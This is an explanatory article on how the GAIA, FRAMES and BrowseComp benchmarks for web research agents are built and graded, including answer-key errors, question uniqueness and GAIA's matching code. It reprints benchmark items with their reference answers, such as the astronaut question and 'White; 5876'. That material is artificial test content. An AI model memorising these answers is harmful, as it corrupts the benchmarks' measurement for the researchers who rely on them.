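# GAIA, BrowseComp and FRAMES: what exact-answer benchmarks for web research agents measure

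## What these benchmarks ask an agent to do

GAIA, BrowseComp and FRAMES are sets of test questions for AI systems that look things up. Each question has one short correct answer, such as a name, a date or a number, and reaching it usually takes several searches, some reading and a little reasoning. A grader compares the system's answer with the benchmark's answer key, and the score is the share of questions the system gets right. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presented 466 questions that people find simple in concept but tedious to work through. Google DeepMind's FRAMES followed in 2024 and OpenAI's BrowseComp in 2025.

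### The system and the question

An agent is a language model that works in repeated steps by calling tools, such as a search engine, a page reader or a code interpreter. *OWL* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) represents an agent as a tuple (M, O, T, π), where M is the underlying model, O is the set of things it can observe, T is the set of tools it can use, and π is the policy, a rule for choosing a tool given an observation. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ, such as a page of search results. The model chooses the action aₜ = π(oₜ), the surrounding software carries it out, and the result becomes the next observation. This repeats until the model gives an answer instead of calling another tool.

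That surrounding software, called the scaffold, supplies the model's tools, prompts, memory and limits. In OWL, which Hu and colleagues built and tested on GAIA, a planner splits the question into subtasks and a coordinator assigns each one to a worker that handles the web, documents and media, or reasoning and code. If a subtask fails, the planner can draw up a new plan. The web worker's prompt includes research advice, such as starting with Wikipedia and keeping queries short, and states that an answer exists. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart to BrowseComp, used a simpler scaffold. It ran every model in the same ready-made framework and allowed ten searches per question.

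The retriever takes a query and returns documents, from the live web or from a fixed collection. The K-BrowseComp tests used Perplexity's commercial search service. Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024) used a much simpler retriever in *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, the paper that introduced FRAMES. It searches an index of Wikipedia and ranks articles by BM25, a formula that scores a document higher if it contains the query's words and gives rare words more weight. The researchers wanted to hold the retriever constant so that the results would reflect how well a model planned its searches rather than the quality of the search engine.

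Every question in these benchmarks is closed-ended, meaning it has one short correct answer, fixed in advance, called the reference answer. An open-ended task, such as "advise our town on whether to introduce congestion charging", has many possible responses that satisfy it to different degrees. Closed-ended questions don't have to be graded by exact match. Fixed code can compare the agent's answer with the reference answer, or a language model can judge whether the two agree.

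Most of the questions are also multi-hop, meaning they require facts from several documents, and you often need one fact to know what to look for next. Krishna and colleagues gave their question writers two examples to explain the idea. Finding the capital of France takes one lookup, but finding which river flows through the city with the Eiffel Tower takes two, because you have to identify the city as Paris before you can look up its river.

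### One question from start to finish

Multi-hop questions can be harder than the Eiffel Tower example suggests. One question from Level 3, the hardest of GAIA's three levels, starts with NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one of whom appears much smaller than the other. The agent has to identify the smaller astronaut's NASA Astronaut Group, or recruitment class, and find the member who had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, excluding anyone who never got there. It has to give that member's last name and his time in space to the nearest minute, separated by a semicolon. The reference answer is "White; 5876".

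GAIA's human annotators recorded how they worked out each question, and Hu and colleagues reprint the annotators' twelve steps for this one. These steps amount to six tasks, most of which can't start until the previous one is finished.

1. Find the picture. In their caption, Nemiroff and Bonnell (2006), in *Apollo 12*, explain that Pete Conrad took the photograph on the Moon while Alan Bean was collecting soil, and that Bean's helmet reflects Conrad.
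2. Decide which man is the smaller one. The caption names both but never compares their sizes, so the agent must either look at the image or realise that a reflection in a helmet is smaller than the man wearing it. The answer is Conrad. An agent that picks Bean ends up in Group 3 instead of Group 2. The member of that group with the least time in space was Bill Anders, at six days and three hours, and the agent would report something like "Anders; 8820". Nothing about that answer looks wrong.
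3. Find Conrad's group. This is NASA Astronaut Group 2, the nine men whom NASA selected in 1962.
4. Look up the time in space for all nine. The annotators opened nine Wikipedia articles, and for members who were still alive they went into the page history to find the version current in August 2023. Skipping a single article can be fatal here. Without Ed White, the shortest total belongs to Neil Armstrong.
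5. Leave out Elliot See, who died in a plane crash in 1966 before making a spaceflight.
6. Convert White's 4 days, 1 hour and 56 minutes into minutes: 4 × 1,440 + 60 + 56 = 5,876.

The question, as Mialon and colleagues print it, asks for a comma as the thousands separator, but the reference answer has no comma. Whether "5,876" passes depends on how the grading code normalizes the two answers before comparing them.

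None of these steps requires much expertise, but the agent has to get all of them right. If it performs each of the twelve recorded steps correctly 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never catches one, it will reach the right answer only about 54% of the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). At 99% per step, the figure rises to 89%. Real agents sometimes check their work, so this is only a rough estimate, but it helps explain why a string of easy steps can make a hard question.

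Hu and colleagues' own system got this question wrong. It identified the right group and collected the flight times of all nine members. It recorded zero minutes for See, with a note that he had never flown, but counted him anyway. GAIA grades only the final answer, so this run gets the same score as one that never found the photograph. Mialon and colleagues list this among the benchmark's limitations. They note that many routes can lead to the right answer, and they saw no simple way to grade them.

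### Why the older question sets stopped being useful

Similar question sets existed well before agents did. Google's Natural Questions (2019) consists of real search queries, with answers that annotators located in a Wikipedia page. HotpotQA (2018) requires facts from more than one article. It has 113,000 questions, according to *LoHoSearch* (2026), a paper on a newer and harder search benchmark. Some of them follow a bridge from one article to another, while others compare two things. SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, returned to single facts. These sets no longer separate browsing systems well, partly because a single good search is often enough. By the time OpenAI launched BrowseComp, it considered SimpleQA "saturated" by models with fast browsing tools, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*. When nearly every system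 that can browse scores near the top, the remaining differences tell you little. A model also may not need to search at all. In tests for *DeepStress* (2026), researchers removed the search tool and asked models to answer from memory. GPT-5 mini still got between 61% and 69% of HotpotQA questions right, depending on its reasoning effort, and the smaller GPT-5 nano got about 55%. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection, neither model got above 2%.

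Those are small models from 2025, so the HotpotQA figures probably understate how much a leading model can now answer without searching. The figures are also consistent with later results: *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026) reports that adding search produced only modest gains on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, which varied by model. If search makes little difference to a benchmark's scores, the benchmark can't measure search skill well.

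### Three ways of making a question hard

GAIA, FRAMES and BrowseComp are all designed to be harder than this, but in different ways. In the table, a quasi-exact match means that fixed code compares the agent's answer with the reference answer after both are put into a standard form. A model judge is a language model that decides whether the two answers agree.

| | GAIA | FRAMES | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
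| Maker | Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT | Google DeepMind, with Harvard | OpenAI |
| Year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Questions | 466 | 824 | 1,266 |
| Source material | Open web, plus attached files such as images and spreadsheets | Wikipedia, 2 to 15 articles per question | Open web |
| Intended difficulty | Simple but tedious for people; three levels, by number of steps and tools | Combining facts across articles, often with arithmetic, tables or dates | Hard for people too; most should need more than ten minutes |
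| Grader | Quasi-exact match | Model judge | Model judge |

GAIA is meant to contain tasks that an ordinary person can do and a machine can't. The people who checked the questions got 92% of them right. A typical Level 1 question asks for one number from one site, such as the enrolment figure of a particular clinical trial on a US government website. At Level 2, an agent might have to read a photographed ice cream label and compare the butterfat content with a federal standard. Many questions test whether the agent can open a spreadsheet or interpret an image as well as whether it can search. The astronaut question is a mild case of this, since a caption gives most of the information the agent needs from the picture.

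FRAMES questions use only Wikipedia, and more of their difficulty lies in reasoning with the facts once the agent has found them. One example is who won the Oscar for costume design sixteen years before Leonardo DiCaprio won best actor. The agent has to find the year of DiCaprio's win, subtract sixteen, and search again. About 70% of the questions need only two or three articles.

BrowseComp doesn't require its tasks to be easy for people. A typical question combines several characteristics of something obscure. Each characteristic fits many candidates, and the agent may have to search tens or even hundreds of websites to find the one that fits them all. The question writers also confirmed that OpenAI's models at the time couldn't solve the questions. An agent can be good at GAIA's sequences of small operations and still give up too early on a BrowseComp question, so scores on the three benchmarks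 shouldn't be treated as measures of the same ability.

### What a right answer is evidence of

Answers in all three benchmarks are easy to check. People needed nearly 18 minutes on average for a Level 3 question in GAIA, while a computer can compare "White; 5876" with the key instantly. Mialon and colleagues liken this to proof of work, a scheme in which a computer has to solve a laborious problem whose solution is easy to verify. The comparison is partly apt, because a correct answer is strong evidence of more than luck. Even someone who knew the group would have to choose among eight men who flew and thousands of possible totals, whereas blind guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options earns about a quarter of the marks.

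A correct answer is weaker evidence of what the agent did to get it. A proof-of-work problem has no practical shortcut around the computation, but a factual question can have several shortcuts around the research. The agent might have done all the research, or it might have remembered part of it. Mialon and colleagues found that GPT-4 with no web access solved some questions for which their annotators had needed a browser, mostly because it already knew the intermediate facts. The title of *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) asks whether search agents are "Just Verifying What They Already Know". The agent might also have been right by a kind of accident. The annotators noticed that See's Wikipedia article listed no time in space. An agent that sorted the listed times would have dropped him without applying the rule about people who never flew. It would have scored full marks on a question that Hu and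 colleagues' system failed after recording See's situation correctly.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is taken to measure. It depends on the claim being made as much as on the test. These benchmarks seem a fairly direct test of whether an agent can often find and combine scattered facts when someone has specified exactly what to look for, but a much less direct test of whether it can do research. OpenAI made a similarly limited claim for BrowseComp, comparing it to programming competitions, which it called an "incomplete but useful" benchmark for coding agents, as InfoQ reports. Mialon and colleagues concede that some GAIA questions sound unnatural because they carry the detail needed to guarantee a single answer. They write that a real user would ask something vaguer, and that a useful assistant would cite its sources or keep to the most trustworthy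 one. They left both out of GAIA because they are difficult to grade factually.

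## Writing a question with exactly one correct answer

A benchmark score is only as reliable as its answer key. For the key to be right, the writer of a question has to know the answer, and no other answer can fit. The answer should also be quick to verify. A question can lack any one of these properties and still have the other two. Someone who asks for "a scientist who won a Nobel Prize" can know an answer that anyone can check in seconds, but hundreds of other names are also correct. The number of bricks in the Empire State Building is a single number, but probably nobody knows it. A patient writer could count how often "the" appears in a printed encyclopedia, but checking the count by hand would take as long as making it.

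GAIA and FRAMES question writers mostly started from documents and worked towards an answer, which they could get wrong. BrowseComp's writers started from an answer and wrote a question to fit it, so they could easily overlook another correct answer.

### GAIA: two more people have to get the same answer

Mialon and colleagues wrote an initial set of questions and gave them as examples to paid annotators, who wrote more. Most questions rest on one or more sources that settle the answer, such as a file that comes with the question or a web page that seems trustworthy and unlikely to disappear. Some questions are puzzles that need no outside source. Writers typically combined a fact from one page with a fact from another and wrote down the result.

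The annotators' instructions covered all three properties. The answer had to be a number or at most a few words, it couldn't already exist on the internet in plain text, and it couldn't change over time, which ruled out relying on pages that might vanish. Annotators also had to find the question "interesting", meaning that an assistant able to answer it would be a real help. Mialon and colleagues later added a check of robots.txt, the file where a website's owner lists pages that automated visitors should avoid. An agent that respects the file can't answer a question if the evidence is on one of those pages.

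Each writer also recorded the steps, the tools and the time that the question took, and the steps and tools determine its level:

- Level 1 questions need at most one tool and no more than five steps.
- Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and a mix of tools.
- Level 3 questions have no upper limit on either.

The final set has 146 questions at Level 1, 245 at Level 2 and 75 at Level 3. The boundaries between levels are loose, partly because annotators decided for themselves what counted as a step. The clinical trial question mentioned earlier is at Level 1, but its writer recorded eight steps, including searching Google for "nih" and clicking "More".

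Most of the work went into making sure each question had only one answer. Writers rarely notice ambiguity in their own questions. A question about a web page can seem clear to its writer but have a different answer in another version of the page. Mialon and colleagues therefore asked two new annotators to answer every question independently. If both matched the writer's answer, the team kept the question. If they didn't, and human error couldn't explain the mismatch, the team repaired or removed the question.

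Of 623 questions drafted for GAIA, 68% were valid as written. The figure was 75% at Level 1, 68% at Level 2 and only 47% at Level 3, the hardest level, even though the writers had careful instructions. If every valid draft went into the final set of 466, the team repaired only about 40 of the others and threw out more than 150. Mialon and colleagues estimate that each question took about two hours of annotator time in total.

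A question is valid if both newcomers matched the writer's answer, or if one matched and the other had made a mistake. Somebody therefore had to decide whether a mismatch came from a careless reader or an ambiguous question. GAIA's human score of 92% is the newcomers' success rate on valid questions only. At most one newcomer could get a valid question wrong, so an 8% error rate means that about 16% of valid questions had one wrong answer. At Level 3, where the human score is 87%, it was about one in four. Those answer keys aren't necessarily wrong, but the check is somewhat weaker than three people agreeing every time. It would also miss an error that all three people copied from the same page.

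### FRAMES: a failed attempt at automation

Because human annotation is expensive, Krishna and colleagues first tried prompting a language model to write questions that needed information from several articles. More than 30% of the results contained hallucinated questions or answers, and the model struggled to write questions that needed more than four articles. After the researchers cleaned the set by hand, the same model could answer only about 32% of the remaining questions, so it was evidently better at writing hard questions than at answering them.

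That was a 2024 model, and current ones would probably hallucinate much less. Still, the makers of newer benchmarks don't rely entirely on models. *K-BrowseComp*, from 2026, has 100 synthetic questions and 300 that its authors verified by hand.

Krishna and colleagues kept the model's instructions and gave them to people instead. Annotators wrote 824 questions, each with its answer and a list of the 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles needed to reach it. Annotators also labelled each question with one or more of five reasoning types:

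- Numerical reasoning involves counting, comparing or calculating.
- Tabular reasoning means getting a figure out of a table or an information box.
- Multiple constraints means finding the one thing that meets several conditions. This is the largest group, at about 36%.
- Temporal reasoning means working through a timeline.
- Post-processing means transforming the result at the end, for example by writing a year in Roman numerals.

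FRAMES used simpler quality checks than GAIA. Annotators removed yes-or-no questions, which a model could get right half the time by guessing. Three months after collecting the data, they rechecked whether each answer was correct and supported by the listed articles, and dropped 5.5% of the questions because their answers were no longer true.

### BrowseComp: starting from the answer

The writer of an inverted question starts from a known answer and lists facts that together identify it. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) says that BrowseComp's writers chose a person, place or thing, selected a set of its properties, and asked for the one that had all of them. *LakeQA* (2026), a benchmark paper that also describes several earlier benchmarks, says the writers kept adding conditions until the target was the only solution.

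Suppose a writer starts from an imaginary woman, Oda Brennick, who trained as a vet, published one book of poems and later became mayor of a small town. The writer then asks, "Which vet published a book of poems and later served as mayor of a town?" Someone who already has the name can check it with three lookups, but someone who doesn't may have to work through long lists of vets, poets or mayors. Inversion takes little effort and produces a question that is hard to answer but easy to check, and the writer knows the answer from the start.

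BrowseComp's writers then had to show that their questions were hard:

1. They ran up to five simple searches to confirm that the answer didn't turn up directly.
2. They confirmed that existing models couldn't solve the question. These included ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent.
3. They checked that another person couldn't find the answer within ten minutes. If someone could, the writer added criteria to make the question harder.

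These BrowseComp checks all test whether the answer is hard to find, not whether it is the only one. A GAIA question could pass only if a second person reached the writer's answer, whereas a BrowseComp question passed if the second person failed. If that person found a different but equally good answer, GAIA's check would expose the flaw, but a ten-minute difficulty test could count the person as having failed and make the question look suitably hard.

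Filtering out questions that models can solve can raise the share of faulty questions. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of drafts have a wrong key and that models can solve half of the sound drafts. Models will almost never match a wrong key, so nearly all the faulty drafts pass the filter, while half of the sound ones are removed. The faulty share rises from 5% to about 9.5% (0.05 ÷ 0.525). If the models can solve 90% of the sound drafts, it rises to about 34%. A benchmark writer who filters against a very strong model therefore probably needs to check the keys especially carefully.

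OpenAI removed around 21 questions with ambiguous or incorrect answers, reducing the set from 1,287 to 1,266, according to *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*, a summary by Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine-learning tools. The summary also describes a review of questions that Deep Research had failed in all 64 attempts. For most of them, the agent could find supporting evidence once it was given the answer. This is good evidence that those reference answers fit their questions, but it doesn't show whether other answers fit too.

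### When the clues fit someone else

Three unusual facts about one person can feel as if they must single her out. Whether they do depends on how many other people the facts might describe. Let N be the number of other candidates, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the share of them who fit each clue. Suppose also that the clues are independent, so that fitting one clue makes a candidate neither more nor less likely to fit another. With k clues, the expected number of other matches is then

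λ = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

The chance of no other matches is (1 − p₁p₂…pₖ)ᴺ, which is very close to e^(−λ) when the product of the frequencies is small.

For the poetry-writing mayor, suppose, again with invented numbers, that the web has usable biographies of 1,000,000 other people. One in 100 trained as a vet, one in 50 has published a book of poems, and one in 200 has served as a mayor. The product of those frequencies is one in a million, so λ = 1. On average, one other person fits the question, and the chance that no other person does is about 37%.

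Now the writer adds the year of Brennick's birth, which one in 100 candidates shares. The expected number of other matches falls to 0.01, and the chance that the answer is unique rises to about 99%. To avoid making the search much easier, the writer can say that she was born in the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, which is as precise as "1932" but much less useful as a search term.

Real clues are rarely independent, though. Vets often work in small towns, where a well-known local professional may be more likely than average to become mayor. Suppose that one in 20 of the vets who publish poems have been mayors, instead of one in 200. Then λ is 10 rather than 1, and the question almost certainly has another answer. Clues that rarely go together make another answer less likely, but the writer would have to know that they rarely do.

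The last column of the table below gives the chance that a flawless agent gets credit for such a question. This assumes that the agent stops at the first person it finds who fits every clue, and that everyone who fits is equally likely to be found first. The chance that this person is the one in the answer key is then (1 − e^(−λ)) ÷ λ.

| Clues | Expected other matches (λ) | Chance of a unique answer | Chance that a flawless agent gets credit |
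|---|---|---|---|
| Vet, poet, mayor (independent) | 1 | 37% | 63% |
| The same, plus birth year | 0.01 | 99% | 99.5% |
| Vet, poet, mayor (mayors ten times as common among such vets) | 10 | 0.005% | 10% |
| The same, plus birth year | 0.1 | 90% | 95% |

The formula also shows a tradeoff between difficulty and uniqueness. Vague clues make a question hard to search for, but each one rules out few candidates. To get λ down to 0.01 among a million candidates, a writer needs four independent clues if each fits one candidate in 100, eight if each fits one in ten, and 27 if each fits half.

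In practice the writer knows neither N nor the frequencies. The writer needs only one lookup per clue to confirm that the reference answer fits, but would have to check every candidate to prove that no other answer does. A question can therefore have other correct answers even when the reference answer is easy to verify.

Some hard questions use a chain of links instead of overlapping clues like these. *K-BrowseComp* separates these "multi-hop" questions from "parallel-branching" ones, in which several independent conditions have to intersect. The set its authors checked by hand has 160 multi-hop questions and 140 parallel-branching ones. A multi-hop chain has a unique answer if every link leads to exactly one thing. Many links do. For example, a person has one date of birth, and a clinical trial has one final enrolment figure. Other links seem to lead to one thing but can lead to several.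 "The team he used to play for" may be several teams, and "the author of the story" may be three people. A question writer thinking of one team can easily miss the others.

### How often rivals turn up

*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp, gives the most direct evidence of how often inversion fails. Ten contributors with master's degrees or doctorates wrote inverted questions about the Chinese web, usually combining at least two kinds of condition, such as a time and a place. They tried three keyword combinations on each of three search engines and rewrote the question if the answer appeared on a first page of results. They also rewrote questions that GPT-4o and DeepSeek could both answer easily with web search.

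This produced 480 drafts. Other contributors then tried to solve them using only search engines, and solved 76 within ten minutes. The procedure up to this point is much like BrowseComp's, but Zhou and colleagues then gave the remaining 404 questions to five AI systems and asked annotators to check any answer that differed from the key. If a different answer met all the conditions, they rejected the question. This removed 115 of the 404 questions, or 28%, and left 289.

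A 28% failure rate is high for questions that educated writers had designed to have one answer. If every question had the same λ, that rate would mean λ was about 0.34, or one spare match for every three questions. The true rate was probably higher, because annotators could reject a question only if one of the five systems produced a rival answer. The figure can't be applied directly to BrowseComp, which had different writers working with a different part of the web, but it does show that a writer's own sense that the clues are sufficient isn't reliable enough.

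*LiveBrowseComp* used much the same check in 2026. Several language models generated a broad pool of candidate answers, and verifiers looked for any besides the reference answer that met every condition. Three verifiers, who didn't know one another's identities, assessed each question, and a fourth cross-checked their results. To qualify, question writers had to attempt ten BrowseComp questions using only web search and solve at least two, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up.

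Checking every candidate answer is impossible, so it is sensible to ask models for rivals and check only the plausible ones. This works best when the models are good at finding near misses, and they seem to be. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FineVerify*, split BrowseComp-Plus questions into separate conditions and had models check candidate answers against each one. In a small sample of wrong answers from Gemini 3 Flash, the model judged that 81% of the conditions held, compared with 43% for GPT-5 mini. A wrong answer that meets four of five conditions would become a second right answer if the question omitted the fifth.

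### Wrong keys in BrowseComp

Building BrowseComp-Plus also involved a large-scale check of the original questions. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, needed documents that supported every clue for their fixed collection, and BrowseComp supplied only questions and answers. They lost about a third of the questions along the way:

| Stage | Questions left | Questions lost | Why |
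|---|---|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | 1,266 | | |
| OpenAI's o3 searches for evidence, with the answer in hand | 1,142 | 124 | The model declined to answer or produced badly formatted output |
| Software downloads the cited pages | 1,005 | 137 | At least one page wouldn't download, or the model had made up its address |
| People verify the evidence | 830 | 175 | Mostly because they couldn't find enough evidence with reasonable effort |

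The first 261 losses reflect the limits of o3 and of the downloading software. The last 175 are more informative because a person had looked at each question, but most of these also reflect missing evidence, not a proven error. The losses therefore don't show that a third of BrowseComp is wrong. Fourteen student annotators spent more than 400 hours marking the passage that justified each clue and searching for at least 20 minutes before giving up on a question. Twenty minutes isn't long for questions meant to defeat a ten-minute search, even for someone who already has the answer.

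Chen and colleagues also excluded 42 questions that required distances from Google Maps. These questions are sound, and an agent with access to a map service could answer them, but a fixed set of documents can't easily supply the distances. Another 13 excluded questions had ambiguous answers, including one where the answer key named only one of three usernames credited with a piece of writing.

Some questions were also wrong. The writer of one had confused two people with the same name. One of them had written the book in the question, but the clue about the author's later career described the other. No one fits both clues, so the number of correct answers in the formula is zero. Adding more clues can only make this more likely. A writer who works backwards from a known answer can still get facts about it wrong.

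Zhao and colleagues audited a random sample of 200 of the 830 questions that got through and confirmed errors in 10. They flagged a question if a model produced the reference answer but couldn't find support for one of the conditions, or if repeated attempts produced several different answers that passed every check. People then reviewed the flagged questions. One error involved another pair of people with the same name, and a second was a question about a player's former team when the player had several.

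The audit's error rate of 5% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9% and includes only errors that its method could catch. Zhao and colleagues reviewed only the questions that their system flagged. Their models searched BrowseComp-Plus's collection of about 100,000 documents, so they would have missed a rival answer whose biography is elsewhere on the web. The total error rate is therefore probably higher than 5%.

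These errors survived the earlier verification, which is a bit surprising because annotators had to confirm that every clue had support. They probably missed the ambiguous questions because they were checking documents gathered to support the reference answer, so they could confirm that it fit without seeing another answer that also fit. In cases of mistaken identity, each clue does have a supporting document, and the error shows only when someone checks whether the documents are about the same person.

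Some of the questions that failed this audit can still be answered. Where Zhao and colleagues found false clues, the other clues had been enough for a model to give the reference answer. They reworded the same-name question and kept its answer. For the question about the player's teams, they changed the answer key to accept any correct team. They used the corrected questions in their main experiments, so those scores aren't strictly comparable with other results on BrowseComp-Plus.

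### Answers that go out of date

A correct answer key can also become wrong later, sometimes because the fact itself changes. *LiveBrowseComp* discarded candidate events whose answers might still change, such as a film's total box-office takings, live league standings and chart positions. K-BrowseComp also required its writers to choose answers that don't change over time.

Krishna and colleagues dealt with this by adding dates. For example, they reworded a question about the holders of football's World Cup to begin "As of August 1, 2024". The date fixes the correct answer, but web pages keep changing. An agent that answers the question in 2026 will find pages about the current holders and have to work out who held the title on that date. GAIA's astronaut question is also dated, asking about time in space as of August 2023. Dated questions like these may get harder over time.

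The 5.5% of FRAMES questions that expired in three months give a rough idea of how quickly undated facts can become outdated. At a constant rate, about 20% would expire within a year (1 − 0.945⁴ ≈ 0.20). The rate for the remaining questions is probably much lower, because the recheck removed those whose answers changed fastest and added dates keep many of the other answers from changing. A single recheck isn't enough to determine how many of the 824 answers have changed since 2024.

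In other cases the fact stays the same but the page that supports it disappears. Mialon and colleagues expected this to happen to GAIA and tried to choose sources that would last. They gave three examples of websites they thought unlikely to disappear, and one of them, Papers With Code, shut down in 2025. Once a page is gone, an agent may have no honest way to find the correct answer, but it is still marked wrong if it fails.

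One remedy is to freeze the evidence so that others can reproduce results. BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection, and LiveBrowseComp keeps archived snapshots of its benchmark. But an agent that searches a frozen collection no longer has to cope with the live web. The other remedy is to keep updating the questions. Mialon and colleagues called static benchmarks "broken benchmarks in the making" and suggested removing GAIA's broken questions and adding new ones every year. Agents would still have to search the live web, but scores from different years would come from different tests.

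### How wrong keys limit a score

If a share e of the answer keys are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 1 − e, because the grader marks it wrong on the questions with wrong keys. For example, if 5% of the keys are wrong, it scores 95%.

If a fraction e of the answer keys are wrong, a system with true accuracy a scores about a × (1 − e). This assumes that its mistakes don't happen to match the wrong keys and that it does equally well on questions with right and wrong keys. With 5% of the keys wrong, systems with true accuracies of 80% and 90% would score 76% and 85.5%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 9.5, but the order stays the same.

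Errors in the answer key matter much more when scores are high. A system that is right 99% of the time would score about 94%, and about five in six of its apparent mistakes would be errors in the key. Comparing two systems at that level mostly measures how they handle broken questions.

An ambiguous question lowers the maximum expected score less than a wrong key does. If a question has m equally good answers and the key lists only one, a perfect system gets credit about 1/m of the time. With 2% of keys wrong and another 3% of questions having two valid answers, the maximum would be 96.5%. A question with one false clue may not lower the maximum at all if the remaining clues still lead to the reference answer, so the 5% from the BrowseComp-Plus audit can't simply be used as e.

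High scores can also put an upper limit on e. If a system scores 97% on a benchmark without having seen the answers, at most about 3% of the keys can be impossible to match. The best result in Zhao and colleagues' experiments on GAIA was 96.9%, on a subset that excludes questions requiring vision or files. This is only mildly reassuring about that part of GAIA, because their figures imply that the subset had just 64 questions, of which the system missed two. A model also graded the answers, so the score doesn't show how many would have passed GAIA's own matching code.

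In a benchmark with more complicated answer keys, the effect can be much larger than a few points. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) is a corrected version of a data engineering benchmark in which an agent has to build tables that match reference tables. After the corrections, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 46 correct results out of 203 (23%) to 66 (33%). A second agent, which had scored differently on the original, also got 66. Part of the change came from correcting wrong reference values, and part came from fixing scoring rules that had rejected correct output and removing columns that no agent could have matched.

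A score above the ceiling would be a bad sign. If careful auditors have found that 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a system that scores 98% must have matched some of the wrong ones. It may have made the same mistakes as the question writers, perhaps by relying on the same inaccurate page, or it may have had access to the answer key.

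## Deciding whether an answer matches

Even with a perfect answer key, a grader has to decide whether "Ed White, 5,876 minutes" matches "White; 5876". GAIA, FRAMES and BrowseComp do not all do this by comparing two strings, although people often describe all three as exact-match benchmarks. Chen and colleagues, for example, write that BrowseComp's short answers allow "simple answer matching", but their experiments on BrowseComp-Plus used GPT-4.1 as the judge.

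All three benchmarks compare an answer with a key, but only GAIA does so with fixed code, which always gives the same verdict on the same two strings. FRAMES and BrowseComp use a model as the judge. It can match answers that are worded differently but mean the same thing, but it can also get this wrong, and it may give different verdicts on the same pair.

### GAIA's scoring code

Mialon and colleagues tell the agent to end its response with "FINAL ANSWER:" followed by a number, as few words as possible, or a comma-separated list. Numbers should have no commas or units, and strings should have no articles or abbreviations, unless the question says otherwise. Whoever runs the test has to extract the text after the label, because the scoring function compares everything it receives.

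The scoring code that Hugging Face publishes with GAIA's leaderboard never looks at the question. It chooses one of three procedures from the form of the reference answer:

1. **Number.** If the reference answer reads as a number, the code deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer and tries to read the rest as a number. The two numbers have to be equal. If the rest isn't a number, the answer fails.
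2. **List.** If the reference answer isn't a number but contains a comma or semicolon, the code splits both answers at every comma and semicolon. If the lists have different lengths, the answer fails immediately. Otherwise the code compares the items in order, treating numbers as above and ignoring spaces and capitals in strings. Every item has to match.
3. **String.** For anything else, the code removes spaces, punctuation and capitals from both answers and checks whether the results are identical. A comment in the code gives "sea gull" and "seagull" as a pair that should match.

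The examples below show how different answers to the astronaut and ice cream questions are scored. The ice cream question's reference answer, "+4.6", means 4.6% more butterfat than the federal standard.

| Reference answer | Agent's answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| White; 5876 | white,5876 | Pass | A comma separates items as well as a semicolon does |
| White; 5876 | White; 5876% | Pass | The code deletes the percent sign |
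| White; 5876 | White; 5,876 | Fail | The code finds three items instead of two |
| White; 5876 | White; 5876 minutes | Fail | "5876 minutes" isn't a number |
| White; 5876 | Ed White; 5876 | Fail | "edwhite" isn't "white" |
| White; 5876 | White; 5875 | Fail | The numbers have to be equal |
| +4.6 | 4.6 | Pass | The plus sign doesn't change the number |
| +4.6 | +4.60% | Pass | The code deletes the percent sign |
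| +4.6 | 4.6 percent | Fail | "4.6 percent" isn't a number |
| +4.6 | + 4.6 | Fail | Python can't read a number with a space after the sign |
| +4.6 | 4,6 | Fail | Without the comma, this is 46 |

The third row is a problem because an agent that follows the question's instruction about thousands separators writes "White; 5,876" and fails, while one that ignores the instruction passes. The code deletes commas when the whole answer is a number, but it splits a list at the commas before it cleans up the numbers.

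Most of the code's mistakes are false rejections like this one. "Saint Petersburg" doesn't match "St. Petersburg", and "O'Brien" with a curly apostrophe doesn't match "O'Brien" with a straight one, because the code removes only basic keyboard punctuation. False acceptances are possible, but the examples are somewhat contrived. If the reference answer were a football score of "1-10", the code would accept "11-0", since both become "110".

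Fixed code has the advantage that anyone can find these faults by reading it. The faults also affect every agent in the same way, although an agent whose developers have studied the format will lose fewer points.

### FRAMES: looking for the answer in the response

Krishna and colleagues give their judge the question, the response and the reference answer, and ask whether the response contains the reference answer. They tell it to look for equivalent information and to ignore the exact wording unless the wording is crucial to the meaning. The judge writes an explanation and then "TRUE" or "FALSE". It would probably mark the response "He flew for 5,876 minutes in total, and his name was Ed White" as "TRUE".

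To find out how reliable this is, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with human ones. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the two agreed 96% of the time, and Cohen's kappa was 0.889. Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave verdicts at random in the same proportions as its actual verdicts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

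Putting the two FRAMES figures into the formula gives a pₑ of about 0.64, as would happen if the humans and the judge each gave the more common verdict to about 76% of the responses (0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 0.64). Disagreement between the judge and the humans was therefore about 89% lower than expected by chance.

A judge's accuracy alone can be misleading on a hard benchmark. If only 2% of an agent's answers are right, a judge that rejects every answer agrees with human graders 98% of the time, but its kappa is zero.

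Neither figure shows which way the judge's mistakes went, and this affects the scores. Let a be the agent's true accuracy, s the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and t the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The expected score is then

a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − t)

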